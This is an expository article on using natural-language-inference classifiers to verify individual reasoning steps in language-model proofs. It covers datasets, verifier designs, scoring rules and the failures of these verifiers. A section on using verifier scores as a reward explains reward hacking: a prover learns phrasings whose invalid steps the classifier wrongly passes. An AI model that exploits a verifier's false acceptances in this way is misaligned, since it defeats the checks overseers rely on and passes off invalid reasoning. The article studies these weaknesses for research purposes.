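# Entailment classifiers as verifiers of reasoning steps, and the shortcuts that let invalid steps pass

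## Entailment, proof steps and the classifiers that check them

Natural-language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one piece of text follows from another. Researchers in language processing took it up in the early 2000s because search engines, question-answering systems and summarizers all need to recognize when one sentence supports another that is worded differently. A model trained for the task is an NLI classifier. A written argument is a series of claims that one thing follows from others, so the same classifier can also check an argument one inference at a time, even if another language model wrote it.

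### Trees, steps and validity

One multiple-choice question from school science asks which of four objects a magnet will stick to: a belt buckle, a wooden table, a plastic cup or a paper plate. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, describe a system that answers such questions by building a tree of reasons. For the belt buckle the tree looks like this:

- Leaf fact: A belt buckle is made of metal.
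- Leaf fact: Metal is sometimes magnetic.
- Intermediate conclusion from these two facts: A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic.
- Leaf fact: A magnet will stick to magnetic metals.
- Target claim, from the intermediate conclusion and the magnet fact: A magnet will stick to a belt buckle.

The leaf facts are the argument's assumptions, and the target claim is what the whole tree should establish. Each step derives a new sentence, its conclusion, from one or more premises. This tree has two steps. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) defines a proof the same way. Every sentence above the leaves is the conclusion of one step, and the sentences directly below it are the premises. Tafjord and colleagues point out that the word "proof" is used for convenience, since these trees lack the guarantees of formal deduction.

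A step is valid when a reader who accepts the premises should accept the conclusion. Validity depends on the link between the sentences, so a valid step can have a false conclusion. Tafjord and colleagues give the example of a tree that concludes that a rabbit has six legs from the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. The step is valid, but the conclusion is false because the second premise is false.

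An invalid step is harder to spot when its conclusion is true. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) collected arguments that language models had written for answers to science questions. The conclusion of one was that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises were that the canyon's landscape has changed by widening, that erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. The premises and the conclusion are all true. But the premises don't link erosion to the widening, and the annotators gave the step 2 out of 5 for sufficiency. A checker that judged only whether the conclusion was plausible would pass it.

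A step verifier is any model that scores the validity of a reasoning step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) defines the score as the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, so that an early mistake does not lower the score of every later step.

The first large collection of such steps is EntailmentBank, which Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*. It contains 1,840 trees with 5,881 steps, all for grade-school science questions. Three trained student annotators wrote the trees, spending about 20 minutes on each tree, and a different annotator then reviewed the individual steps. The average tree has 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps, and a typical step joins two facts. For example, light reflects off reflective objects and a mirror is a kind of reflective object, so light reflects off a mirror. The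 annotators wrote only steps they thought valid, so anyone training a checker on EntailmentBank has to find invalid examples elsewhere.

### What counts as following

The belt-buckle tree is invalid in formal logic. A conclusion follows logically only if it cannot be false when the premises are true, and a buckle could be made of brass, a metal that is not magnetic. Most readers would still accept the step, and NLI uses their looser standard.

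Under the most widely cited definition, from Ido Dagan and colleagues, a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most probably true. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) give examples of inferences that meet this definition. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France", although the inference requires knowing that Paris is in France. "Most of the passengers survived" entails that some died, because a writer who knew that everyone survived would have said so. They object that the definition also counts a text saying that John entered a million-ticket raffle as entailing that he lost. A reader would infer that he most probably lost, but the text leaves open who won. They propose asking instead whether a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, rather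 than only that it is probably true.

The repair matters more for proofs than for single pairs of sentences, because doubt can build up along a chain if each step need only follow "most probably". If ten steps each hold with probability 0.95, independently of one another, the probability that all of them hold is only about 0.6. Korman and colleagues also show that entailment in the reader's sense can hold at every step of a chain without holding from start to finish. Each line of a long mathematical proof may follow plainly from the line before, even though no ordinary reader of the axioms would be justified in inferring the theorem. That result is not a problem here, since a proof is meant to bridge such gaps.

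Annotators also apply different standards for entailment. In *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017), Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier deliberately asked whether a conclusion was "very probably" true of a scene, rather than "definitely" true as in earlier work. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) notes that most NLI research still assumes a single true label for each pair, although much of the disagreement reflects legitimate differences in interpretation. The problem is worse for proof steps. Weir and colleagues found raw agreement of 70% and 61% in two earlier collections whose annotators had answered little more than whether the reasoning went wrong. They replaced that question with separate ratings for the relevance, factual truth and redundancy of the premises and for whether the premises together were sufficient, backed by more than 30 written conditions. Agreement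 rose to 79%. Even careful experts therefore disagree on about one step in five before they discuss it, so some of a verifier's measured errors are cases where the label itself is disputable.

### From sentence pairs to a score

Two large corpora supply most of the training data for NLI classifiers. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built one of them, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), from photo captions. They showed crowd workers a caption without its photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). In the example from the instructions, the original caption is that two dogs are running through a field. The new captions are that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are chasing a stick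 (neutral) and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction). NLI papers call the given sentence the premise and the new one the hypothesis. The hypothesis corresponds to the conclusion of a reasoning step with one premise.

About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label. All five labels matched for 58% of these pairs, and at least three matched for 98%.

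Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure on ten kinds of English, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and government documents. Their corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs and almost the same level of agreement. In both corpora, workers wrote each conclusion to fit a label they already knew, so their habits of wording can reveal the label.

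To make a classifier, researchers usually take a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa, feed it the premise and the conclusion as one string, and adjust its weights until its output matches the workers' labels. The last layer of the network produces three numbers, one per label, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(\text{entailment}) = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}}$$

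Here $z_E$, $z_N$ and $z_C$ are the outputs for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Outputs of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the entailment probability, 0.67, matters for checking a step, because a step is invalid whether the premises leave its conclusion open or rule it out. Bowman and colleagues also merged neutral and contradiction when they tested older systems that could only output "entailed" or "not entailed". The user then picks a threshold, say 0.5, and a step passes if its entailment probability is above it.

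A classifier learns what counts as entailment from its training pairs, and most of those are easy. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) distinguish explicit entailments, which a text states more or less outright, from implied ones, which require a further deduction, knowledge of the world or sensitivity to tone. They estimate that only 9% of the entailments in SNLI and 4% of those in MNLI are implied. A large model that they trained on SNLI recognized 94% of the explicit entailments in their test and 50% of the implied ones, and training on MNLI gave 97% and 53%. A proof step that does more than restate its premises is closer to the implied kind, so a classifier trained only on these corpora will probably reject many sound steps.

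### Counting the errors

A verifier makes a false rejection when it rejects a valid step and a false acceptance when it passes an invalid one. The table shows an imaginary verifier tested on 1,000 steps, of which 270 are valid. That proportion is realistic, since 27% of arguments written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT met the standard of Weir and colleagues.

| | Valid steps | Invalid steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
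| Verifier passes | 216 | 146 | 362 |
| Verifier fails | 54 | 584 | 638 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The verifier classifies 800 of the 1,000 steps correctly, an accuracy of 80%. It accepts 146 of the 730 invalid steps and rejects 54 of the 270 valid ones, so its false-acceptance and false-rejection rates are both 20%. Recall, the share of valid steps that pass, is 80%. Precision, the share of passed steps that are valid, is only 60% (216 of 362). Precision is lower because invalid steps far outnumber valid ones, so accepting even 20% of them lets many through.

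Accuracy does not show this, because a verifier that marked every step invalid would score 73% and be useless. Researchers therefore often report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores obtained by treating each class in turn as the one to find. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high. For the verifier in the table, F1 is 0.68 for valid steps and 0.85 for invalid ones, giving a macro-F1 of 0.77. The verifier that marks every step invalid gets 0.42.

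All these figures describe one fixed sample of steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, apply two stricter standards to whole solutions of mathematics problems. Completeness means that the verifier accepts the prover's solution whenever its answer is correct. Soundness means that the verifier accepts no solution with a wrong answer, even one that an adversary wrote to fool it. No neural network is perfectly sound, so Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, require only a low rate of false acceptance under a limited amount of attack. This is still a harder test than a random sample, and closer to what a verifier faces once a model trains against it.

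### Why use a small checker

The usual alternative to checking each step is to check only the final answer, but models can reach right answers by bad reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, raise this objection to most tests of logical reasoning. They also found that models often write proofs with local errors that the same models reject when given the inference on its own. Checking each step separately can therefore catch some errors even when the checker is no more capable than the model that wrote the proof.

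Training on final answers does not reliably fix the problem. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model this way on 40 tasks and measured whether an outside model could settle on an answer from the written reasoning without seeing the question. After training, the outside model did worse at this on 17 of the tasks.

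Exact checkers exist for formal proofs and computer code but not for ordinary prose, where a second language model is a common substitute. *SAFE* (2026), for instance, uses one to examine each step of an answer that draws on several documents, diagnose any error and suggest a correction. Weir and colleagues ruled out GPT-4 as too expensive for their program, which searches for proofs and makes hundreds of entailment judgments per question. They instead trained a RoBERTa classifier on GPT-4's judgments, and it outscored GPT-4 on their expert-labelled test. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that, for checking whole answers, a model with 400 million parameters kept 98.2% of the performance of a much larger set of verifiers while using 0.03% of the computation.

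Safety is another reason to study small verifiers, and Kirchner and colleagues give it as one of theirs. People will increasingly have to judge the work of systems more capable than they are, and using a small verifier to check a strong prover (the model that writes the steps) is an inexpensive way to study that situation. If a strong model can learn to write arguments that a weak checker can reliably assess, people may be able to assess them too.

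### The score as a reward

A developer can also use the verifier's step scores to train the prover by reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the use of this method for reasoning into generating several candidates, evaluating them with an outside signal, and making the successful ones more probable. Suppose a prover writes four proofs of the same target claim and the verifier scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The training algorithm changes the prover's weights to make the word choices in the two above-average proofs more likely and those in the other two less likely, then repeats the process many thousands of times. These changes depend on the score each proof received, regardless of why it received that score.

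With a learned verifier there are two ways to score well. Let $v$ be the score of a step and let $y$ be 1 if the step is valid and 0 if it is not. Over all the steps that the prover writes, the average reward is

$$E[v] = \Pr(\text{valid}) + E[v - y].$$

The first term is the share of valid steps, and the second is the average amount by which the verifier overrates steps. Training raises the sum through whichever term is easier to increase. Reward hacking occurs when the verifier's mistakes raise the reward while the share of valid steps stays flat or falls. The prover doesn't have to intend to cheat, because training makes any phrasing that happens to raise scores more frequent.

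In the table above, 146 invalid steps passed. If these steps shared a feature and the prover came to write only invalid steps with that feature, all of its steps would pass, and the verifier would still get 80% on the old test. Whether a prover trained against an entailment classifier learns to write valid steps, or only steps that pass, depends on what the classifier's false acceptances have in common and how easily the prover can produce more of them.

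## Building a step verifier from an entailment classifier

An NLI classifier compares one premise with one conclusion, but a reasoning step usually has several premises, and a proof has several steps. The designer of a step verifier therefore has to decide which earlier statements to treat as premises, how to present them, what score counts as a pass, how to combine the step scores, and what to use the result for. The standard design is NLProofS, which Yang and colleagues built to prove target claims from a list of given facts.

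The prover in NLProofS is a T5 language model that generates a proof one step at a time. Provers that are given the target claim often generate invalid steps to reach it. For example, one earlier system had to prove that the next new moon will occur on June 30 from the premises that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase returns after 28 days. It generated the conclusion that the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2, although neither premise mentions June. Hiding the target claim prevents this, but then the prover generates many valid steps that don't help prove the target. Yang and colleagues gave the prover the target claim and trained a separate verifier to catch the invalid steps.

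### Choosing the premises

In NLProofS, every fact and intermediate conclusion has a label, and each step the prover generates must list the labels of its premises. The program discards any step that cites a label missing from the proof so far, so the verifier only has to decide whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

Ordinary prose has no labels, and a language model may rely on a premise it was not given. Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025), in *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, therefore check groundedness as well as validity. A step is grounded if each of its premises appears in the source text or as an earlier conclusion. In their example, the text says that every game on a list either won critical acclaim or sold a million units, and that "Legend of Zelda" is on the list but did not win acclaim. It follows that the game sold a million units. A faulty chain concludes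 that the game won acclaim, which is invalid. It then adds the ungrounded premise that acclaimed games sell a million units, and so reaches the right answer.

The validity and grounding checks cannot replace each other. On one set of logic puzzles, 69% of the language model Mixtral's steps were valid and 59% were grounded, while 41% of Llama 2's steps were valid and 89% were grounded.

If the text does not say which premises a step uses, the builder can give the classifier all the earlier statements, only the facts given at the start, or one statement at a time. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares these options on artificial proofs whose rules have the form "if I have VD, I can derive H3". It also tests ROSCOE (Golovneva and colleagues, 2023), a set of metrics that compares sentences in pairs and looks for contradictions. The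 table shows the scores for four claims from one proof.

| Claim | Correct verdict | All earlier statements | Given facts only | ROSCOE, against earlier steps | ROSCOE, against given facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: applies a given rule | Accept | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 6: applies a given rule | Accept | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7: applies a rule that does not exist | Reject | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
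| 8: applies a given rule to the result of claim 7 | Reject | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If the premises include all earlier statements, claim 8 passes because the false result of claim 7 is one of them. Claim 5 fails if the premises are only the given facts, because it depends on an intermediate result that is left out. ROSCOE's comparison with earlier steps accepts everything, since an invented rule need not contradict anything before it. A more basic weakness of pairwise scores is that they cannot confirm a conclusion that needs two premises together. In the belt-buckle proof, "a belt buckle is made of metal" does not by itself entail that the buckle is sometimes magnetic.

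### Formatting the input and finding invalid steps

Yang and colleagues put the premises in random order, join them and the conclusion into one string, and fine-tune RoBERTa to classify the string as valid or invalid. The random order keeps the classifier from relying on a premise's position. The classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1.

Valid steps for training come from the human-written proofs in EntailmentBank. The researchers make the invalid ones automatically by editing these:

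- They remove one or more premises.
- They replace a premise with an irrelevant fact, which they find with BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words.
- They copy one of the premises and use it as the conclusion.

The method takes little effort, but some of the labels are debatable. Removing "metal is sometimes magnetic" from the belt-buckle step leaves the argument that a belt buckle is made of metal, so it is sometimes magnetic. Most readers know the missing fact and would accept the conclusion, which is enough for entailment in the NLI sense. Yang and colleagues nevertheless label the step invalid. They also label steps that copy a premise as invalid. They acknowledge that such steps are technically valid, but provers tend to repeat a premise when they cannot find a real conclusion. Their verifier's score therefore partly measures usefulness.

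Removing or replacing premises leaves the conclusion unchanged, so the same conclusion appears in both valid and invalid steps, which makes the label harder to predict from the conclusion alone. But removing premises also makes invalid steps shorter, and the classifier could learn to use the number of premises as a cue. None of the three edits produces the mistake the verifier is supposed to catch, which is a new and plausible conclusion that the premises don't support, such as the one about June 2.

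Tafjord and colleagues collected more realistic invalid steps for their system, Entailer. They used an early version of it to generate arguments for the three wrong answers to each of 1,313 multiple-choice questions. Crowd workers then judged whether each premise was true and, separately, whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true. This produced 3,391 labelled steps containing a real prover's mistakes, which are also useful for repairing a verifier later. But at least three people had to judge each step, so the data cost much more than automatic edits.

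### Setting a threshold

Entailer discards a candidate step if its validity score is below 0.5. This is a natural default for a score that resembles a probability, but the best threshold depends on how common invalid steps are and how much harm each kind of error does. A system that can easily generate another candidate can use a high threshold, since wrongly rejecting a valid step does little harm. You et al. instead tried every score that occurred in a labelled part of each dataset and kept the threshold with the highest macro-F1. This requires labelled steps from the same kind of text, and the threshold may no longer be suitable if the prover changes.

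NLProofS compares scores only with one another and has no threshold, so a step with a score of 0.4 can enter a proof if the prover generates nothing that scores higher.

### From step scores to a proof score

NLProofS gives a proof the score of its weakest step. Each given fact has a score of 1. Any other sentence $u$, derived by step $s$ from premises $u_1, \dots, u_k$, has the score

$$S(u) = \min\big(v(s),\, S(u_1),\, \dots,\, S(u_k)\big),$$

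where $v(s)$ is the score of the step itself. The proof score is the score of the target claim.

Suppose the first step of the belt-buckle proof, which concludes that a buckle is sometimes magnetic, scores 0.9. That intermediate conclusion then gets min(0.9, 1, 1) = 0.9. If the second step scores 0.7, the target claim gets min(0.7, 0.9, 1) = 0.7. Increasing the second step's score to 0.99 would raise the proof's score only to 0.9, because the first step would then be the weakest.

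Multiplying the scores would give 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The gap between the product and the minimum tends to grow as proofs get longer. For the earlier example of ten steps at 0.95, the product is about 0.6 and the minimum is 0.95. The product is the better estimate of the chance that every step is valid if the scores are accurate probabilities and the errors are independent. The minimum does not penalize a proof for being long, but it treats a proof with five doubtful steps like a proof with one. Either rule can reward a prover for padding its proofs or splitting its steps differently. Yang and colleagues describe the minimum as one simple option and did not compare it with others.

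Entailer uses a product, but it has no given facts to start from. Its prover writes its own premises, and any of them may be false. The same 11-billion-parameter model therefore gives each premise a truth score and each step a separate validity score. The score of a proof with one step is

$$S(\text{claim}) = v(s) \times t(p_1) \times \dots \times t(p_k),$$

where $t(p_i)$ is the truth score of premise $i$. In longer proofs, a premise can use the score of its own supporting proof if that is higher. The system stops extending a branch when further steps no longer raise its confidence. This works well for a claim such as "a suit of armor conducts electricity". The model is unsure of the claim itself but confident that armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity.

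Keeping the two scores separate shows that the argument for the six-legged rabbit is valid but has a false premise. Multiplying them hides this distinction. A step with a validity score of 0.99 and premises scored 0.7 and 0.8 gets 0.55, while a step with a validity score of 0.6 and two premises scored 1.0 gets 0.60 and ranks higher. To find out whether a prover reasons well, researchers need the validity score on its own.

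Worthless steps can also get high validity scores. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly but incorrectly when it relied on proofs. Bad reasoning caused 47% of these failures, and the largest group, 20% of the total, were near-tautologies, in which one premise almost repeats the claim.

### Ranking, filtering and guiding a search

The simplest use of a proof score is to rank finished proofs and keep the best. A filter acts earlier and removes bad steps before the prover builds on them. Entailer does both, since it generates six candidates for a step, drops those below the threshold and keeps the one with the highest score. NLProofS goes further and uses the scores to guide a search over many partial proofs:

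1. The prover writes one complete proof, which gives the target claim a starting score.
2. The program picks part of the proof, and the prover suggests several possible next steps.
3. The verifier scores each suggestion. The program averages this score with the prover's own likelihood, which measures how probable the prover found the text it wrote.
4. The program calculates a score for each new conclusion with the minimum rule. If the conclusion already has a better-scoring derivation, the program ignores the new step. Otherwise it adds the step and updates every later sentence that depends on it.
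5. When a round of suggestions changes nothing, the program returns the best proof of the target claim.

The minimum rule also prevents circular proofs. A conclusion cannot score higher than its premises, so a step that leads back to an earlier sentence cannot improve that sentence's score, and the program ignores the step.

Averaging the verifier's score with the prover's likelihood helps when the verifier is unreliable, but it also lets fluent mistakes through. A step that scores 0.2 from the verifier and 0.9 from the prover averages 0.55, which is higher than the 0.5 for a step that scores 0.6 from the verifier and 0.4 from the prover. The average would also be a poor training reward, because a prover could raise its half of the score just by becoming more confident.

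Yang and colleagues tested how much each score contributes. On EntailmentBank, the prover chose from 25 facts, some of them irrelevant, and a proof counted as correct only if it matched the human-written one. On RuleTaker, a set of artificial puzzles, they measured how often the system gave the right answer.

| Step score | EntailmentBank, fully correct proofs | RuleTaker, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
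| Verifier and prover | 33.3% | 99.3% |
| Prover only | 31.9% | 67.0% |
| Verifier only | 29.7% | 99.3% |
| No search | 31.8% | 64.3% |

The verifier adds 32 percentage points on RuleTaker and 1.4 on EntailmentBank. The full system's EntailmentBank results had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over five training runs, so the benefit there may be smaller or absent.

The difference arises mainly because every target claim in EntailmentBank is provable. The system only has to find a good proof of a true claim, so a prover that always gives high scores can do fairly well. In RuleTaker, a claim may be provable, disprovable or neither. The system tries to prove both the claim and its negation, and a simple classifier chooses the answer from the two proof scores. This works only if bad proofs get low scores. The prover was trained only on valid steps, so it may give a high likelihood to a "proof"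 of a false claim. The verifier's training included invalid steps, so it can lower that proof's score.

A prover that learns from a reward will also attempt claims it cannot prove, so RuleTaker better indicates how useful a verifier is in training. But its sentences come from templates, and a verifier trained on them makes hardly any mistakes. Results on natural text will probably be worse.

Exact match with one reference proof is also a poor measure of validity, because many claims have several valid proofs. The researchers therefore judged 100 steps from each of three systems by hand. They found that 43% of the steps were valid for an earlier system that writes the whole proof at once, 65% for their own prover without verifier-guided search, and 77% for the full system, so nearly a quarter of the steps that survived the search were still invalid. The improvement from adding the search is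 just under two standard errors, so it is likely but not certain to be real.

### Discounting doubtful premises

NLProofS lowers the score of a conclusion that rests on a weak step, but its verifier still treats the weak step's result as an ordinary premise. You and colleagues developed a method called ARES that removes doubtful premises some of the time. It processes a chain of reasoning as follows:

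1. It starts with the given facts and includes each one with a high probability, 0.95 in the main experiments.
2. An entailment model scores the first derived statement against the facts included.
3. The program keeps that statement as a premise for later steps with a probability equal to its score. A statement that scores 0.8 stays in 80% of the time.
4. It scores the next statement against whatever premises remain, and continues to the end of the chain.
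5. It repeats the whole process many times and averages the scores for each statement.

Suppose statement A scores 0.6, and statement B scores 0.9 with A among its premises and 0.1 without it. The average score for B is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. In the four-claim example above, ARES gave scores of 0.79, 0.82, 0 and 0, and was the only method tested that judged all four claims correctly. Claim 8 fails because claim 7 is never included among its premises.

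ARES therefore measures whether a statement is well supported all the way back to the given facts. Claim 8 is a valid step in the sense used so far, because its conclusion follows from its premises. A developer who wants to penalize a prover only for the step that went wrong should score claim 8 with claim 7 assumed true.

A chain with $m$ derived statements has too many combinations of premises to check them all, so ARES relies on random samples. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of $N$ independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true value. The probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. For $m$ statements, the probability that at least one average is that far off is at most $m$ times as large. To keep this below $\delta$, the number of samples must satisfy

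$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 10 steps, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), this is ln(400)/0.02, or about 300 samples. You et al. used 90% confidence, which needs 265. At 95% confidence, a chain ten times longer needs only about 415 samples, but halving the tolerance quadruples the number. In practice, many samples contain the same premises, so the program can reuse their scores. The program needed between 3% and 31% of the theoretical number.

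The guarantee covers only sampling error. It means that the sampled average is close to the average the entailment model would give over all combinations of premises. If the model wrongly scores an invalid step 0.95 every time, the average over 300 samples will also be 0.95. ARES therefore doesn't protect against a prover that has found a phrasing the model scores too highly.

The researchers compared ARES with the simpler methods on four datasets. PRMBench contains mathematical solutions, some with errors inserted, and DeltaBench contains long chains of reasoning from language models. The four-claim example comes from ClaimTrees, and CaptainCookRecipes consists of cooking instructions that may be missing an ingredient. The entailment model was GPT-4o-mini, a prompted language model much larger than a typical NLI classifier. The researchers also compared ARES with a judge, which was the same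 language model prompted to read the whole chain and score all the steps at once. The table gives macro-F1.

| Method | PRMBench | DeltaBench | ClaimTrees | CaptainCookRecipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 0.640 | 0.708 | 0.903 | 0.633 |
| All earlier statements | 0.596 | 0.699 | 0.491 | 0.428 |
| Given facts only | 0.484 | 0.594 | 0.619 | 0.589 |
| ROSCOE, against earlier steps | 0.489 | 0.571 | 0.430 | 0.483 |
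| Judge reading the whole chain | 0.643 | 0.381 | 0.628 | 0.530 |

ARES has a large lead only on ClaimTrees, which the researchers designed so that one error invalidates all later steps. On DeltaBench it barely beats using all earlier statements, and on PRMBench the judge matches it. With a smaller entailment model, Qwen3-4B, ARES came first only on ClaimTrees, and the judge beat it on PRMBench by 0.675 to 0.636. The method is worth the extra computation when errors propagate and the entailment model is good.

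### Language models and logic as alternatives

Many recent verifiers use a large language model in place of the NLI classifier. *SAFE* uses Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on about 11,500 examples. Most of the invalid examples come from a larger model that inserted errors into correct reasoning. The verifier reads the question, ten passages of evidence and the reasoning so far. If it finds an error, the prover, which is the model writing the reasoning, tries again, up to three times. The average accuracy of five provers rose from 76.7% without a verifier to 85.6% with this one. When the provers checked their own steps, it was 75.2%.

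The method requires considerable computation. Across 3,000 questions, the provers and the verifier processed 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words), about 48,000 per question, and the verifier accounted for more than two-thirds of them. Reusing stored computations eliminated 89% of the work. The reported gains are in final answers, so they do not show how many invalid steps the verifier let through.

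Translating steps into formal logic could make the check stricter. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn each step into a logical formula. Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, then tests whether the formula follows from what came before. If it does not, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense. For example, to show that someone born in 2005 is at most 18 in 2023, it adds the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

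The share of chains that passed was 45.2% for logic puzzles, 25.3% for biomedical questions and 15.2% for questions about tax law. On the logic puzzles, 94.1% of the passing chains had correct answers, compared with 75.8% of all chains. The corresponding figures were 87.0% and 80.0% for tax law, and 84.3% and 81.4% for the biomedical questions, a difference of only about three points. Z3 can guarantee that one formula follows from others, but Feng and colleagues point out that the translation may be wrong and that an added premise may be false.

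They also trained a smaller model to prefer chains that pass over chains that fail. This raised its pass rate from 22.9% to 26.8% on the biomedical questions and from 23.2% to 27.8% on the logic puzzles. Its answer accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.7% to 79.4% and from 51.1% to 51.8%. We can't tell from these figures whether the reasoning improved without affecting the answers or the model learned to write steps that are easier to translate.

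VANESSA, the system that Sadeddine and Suchanek built, uses fixed grammatical patterns to split each sentence into simple statements connected by "and", "or" and "if". An NLI classifier decides only whether one simple statement entails another, for instance whether "Alex plays football" entails "Alex does sports". A logical solver then checks whether the reasoning step follows. Without the classifier, the system rarely accepts an invalid step but rejects many valid ones, because it cannot recognize that two differently worded statements mean the same thing. With the classifier, it performs nearly as well as large language models. Any shortcut that the classifier uses on simple statements can still lead the system to accept an invalid step, but the classifier is no longer used to judge the logical structure of the argument.

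### The case for small classifiers

Small classifiers remain useful because a proof search, such as the one by Weir and colleagues, can need hundreds of judgments per question. Entailer, which uses an 11-billion-parameter model to generate and score every candidate, took about 80 seconds per question for one-step proofs and about 360 seconds when proofs could be up to three levels deep. NLProofS, which has a much smaller verifier, averaged 4.4 seconds per problem, compared with 3.3 seconds for the same search without the verifier's scores.

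Reinforcement learning needs far more step scores than a search does. A training run with 10,000 updates, each using 64 four-step proofs, requires 2.56 million.

A common compromise is to have a small classifier discard most candidate steps and a larger model or a person check the rest. This favors a lenient threshold, because the second check can catch invalid steps that the classifier accepts but can't recover valid steps that it discards. If the classifier's score is itself the reward, there is no second check, and every false acceptance rewards the prover for an invalid step.

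## Scoring steps that rest on several premises

A step verifier has to decide whether separate facts fit together, but the single-caption premises in SNLI rarely require that. Bowman and colleagues chose captions that describe scenes fairly literally. According to *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises*, the workers who wrote the conclusions often kept the caption's structure and vocabulary. A classifier can therefore get many labels right using relations between individual words, such as "child" being more general than "girl".

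### Why separate scores fail

The simplest way to use a one-premise classifier is to pair the conclusion with each premise in turn and keep the highest score. Four example steps share the conclusion that Mira's bicycle is behind the school.

| Step | First premise | Second premise | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bicycle is in the red shed. | The red shed is behind the school. | Yes |
| 2 | The bicycle is in the blue shed. | The blue shed is behind the school. | Yes |
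| 3 | The bicycle is in the red shed. | The blue shed is behind the school. | No |
| 4 | The bicycle is in the blue shed. | The red shed is behind the school. | No |

Under the maximum rule, a step passes if either of its premises scores above the threshold. To reject steps 3 and 4, the classifier must score all four of their premises below the threshold. But steps 1 and 2 use the same four premises, so they fail too. A better classifier or a different threshold would not help. Averaging the scores also fails, because the averages for steps 1 and 2 always add up to the same total as those for steps 3 and 4. Whether a step is valid depends on whether both premises mention the same shed, and neither premise contains that information on its own.

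Taking the maximum can also let invalid steps pass. "The library opens at nine on weekdays" supports the conclusion that the library will be open on Tuesday at ten. If a second premise says that the library is closed all week for repairs, the conclusion no longer follows, but the maximum stays the same.

Fact checkers still take the maximum score for long documents. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) split each document into chunks of roughly 400 to 550 tokens, score a claim against every chunk and keep the highest score. This works if one chunk contains all the evidence. To see how often claims depend on linked facts, they had GPT-4o extract the relations between people, places and things in each document, then counted the connected relations behind each supported claim. Between 49% and 57% of claims written by language models needed at least two, compared with 29% of the synthetic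 claims used to train MiniCheck, a leading fact checker. Linked facts often appear in the same chunk, so taking the maximum does less harm here than in a verifier that scores one sentence at a time.

### Joining the premises

The alternative is to join the premises into one text, as NLProofS does. The classifier then has to recognize when two premises refer to the same thing, connect them, ignore irrelevant premises, and detect when a link is missing. A model such as RoBERTa can in principle do this because it processes all the words together, but training on single captions does little to teach it how.

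Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier built their 2017 dataset to test this kind of combination. Each of its 10,000 items has four premises, which are captions that different people wrote for the same photo. The conclusion is a shortened caption of either that photo or an unrelated one. They excluded conclusions that shared more than half their content words with the premises. For 1,000 items, they also asked people to judge the conclusion against each premise separately.

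In 21.8% of those items, none of the labels for the four individual captions matched the label for all four together. All four matched in only 9.8%. In one item, the captions describe a football player in red, players facing each other, and a defensive player waiting for the snap, and the conclusion is "The team waiting". Annotators judged that the four captions together entailed this conclusion but that no single caption did.

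The researchers then tried to recover the joint label from the labels people gave each premise separately. A majority vote was right for 34.6% of items. A second rule chose entailment or contradiction, whichever had more votes, and neutral if they tied. It was right for 41.7% of items. Always answering "contradiction" would be right about as often, since 41.6% of the training items have that label. So even a classifier that judged each premise separately as people do would need a better way to combine the results.

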